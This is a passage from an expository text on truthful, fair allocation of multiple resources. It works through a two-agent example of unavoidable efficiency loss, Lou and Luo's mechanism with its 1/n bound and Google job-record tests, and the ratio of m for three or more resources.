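With two resources, an example with two agents shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose agent 1's scaled needs are 1 and 1/2, and agent 2's are 1/2 and 1. An efficient mechanism must give one of them a utility of at least 2/3, since otherwise some of both resources would be left over. Suppose it is agent 2. Now suppose he needs hardly any of the first resource. He could still claim to need 1/2, so a truthful mechanism must also give him at least 2/3 when he reports honestly. That leaves at most 1/3 of the second resource for agent 1, whose utility is then at most 2/3. Their total utility is at most 4/3. But a fair allocation could give agent 2 half of the second resource and agent 1 nearly all of the first, for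 a total of almost 3/2.

Choosing the best fair allocation would give agents a reason to lie, because an agent can shift the balance between the resources by exaggerating her need for her less important one. Lou and Luo's mechanism removes this incentive by balancing the use of the two resources after leaving out one agent's secondary use on each side. (ChatGPT assisted extensively with this part of the work.) With n agents, the loss is at most 1/n, so it approaches zero as n grows. In tests based on records of jobs on Google's computers, the best fair allocation had a total utility about 1.1% higher than the mechanism's with 10 agents and 0.24% higher with 100.

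With m resources, where m is at least three, any truthful mechanism that guarantees everyone at least the value of an equal split has a fair-ratio of exactly m. With three resources, total utility can therefore fall to a third of the best fair total. Lotteries do not improve the ratio, even if honesty only has to be best in expectation, as long as every outcome keeps the equal-split guarantee. An organiser can still justify dominant resource fairness because no agent does worse than under an equal split and everyone may do better, as both agents did with the 9 processors. Its guaranteed total utility is not a reason to choose it over an equal split of every resource, which has the same worst-case ratio.
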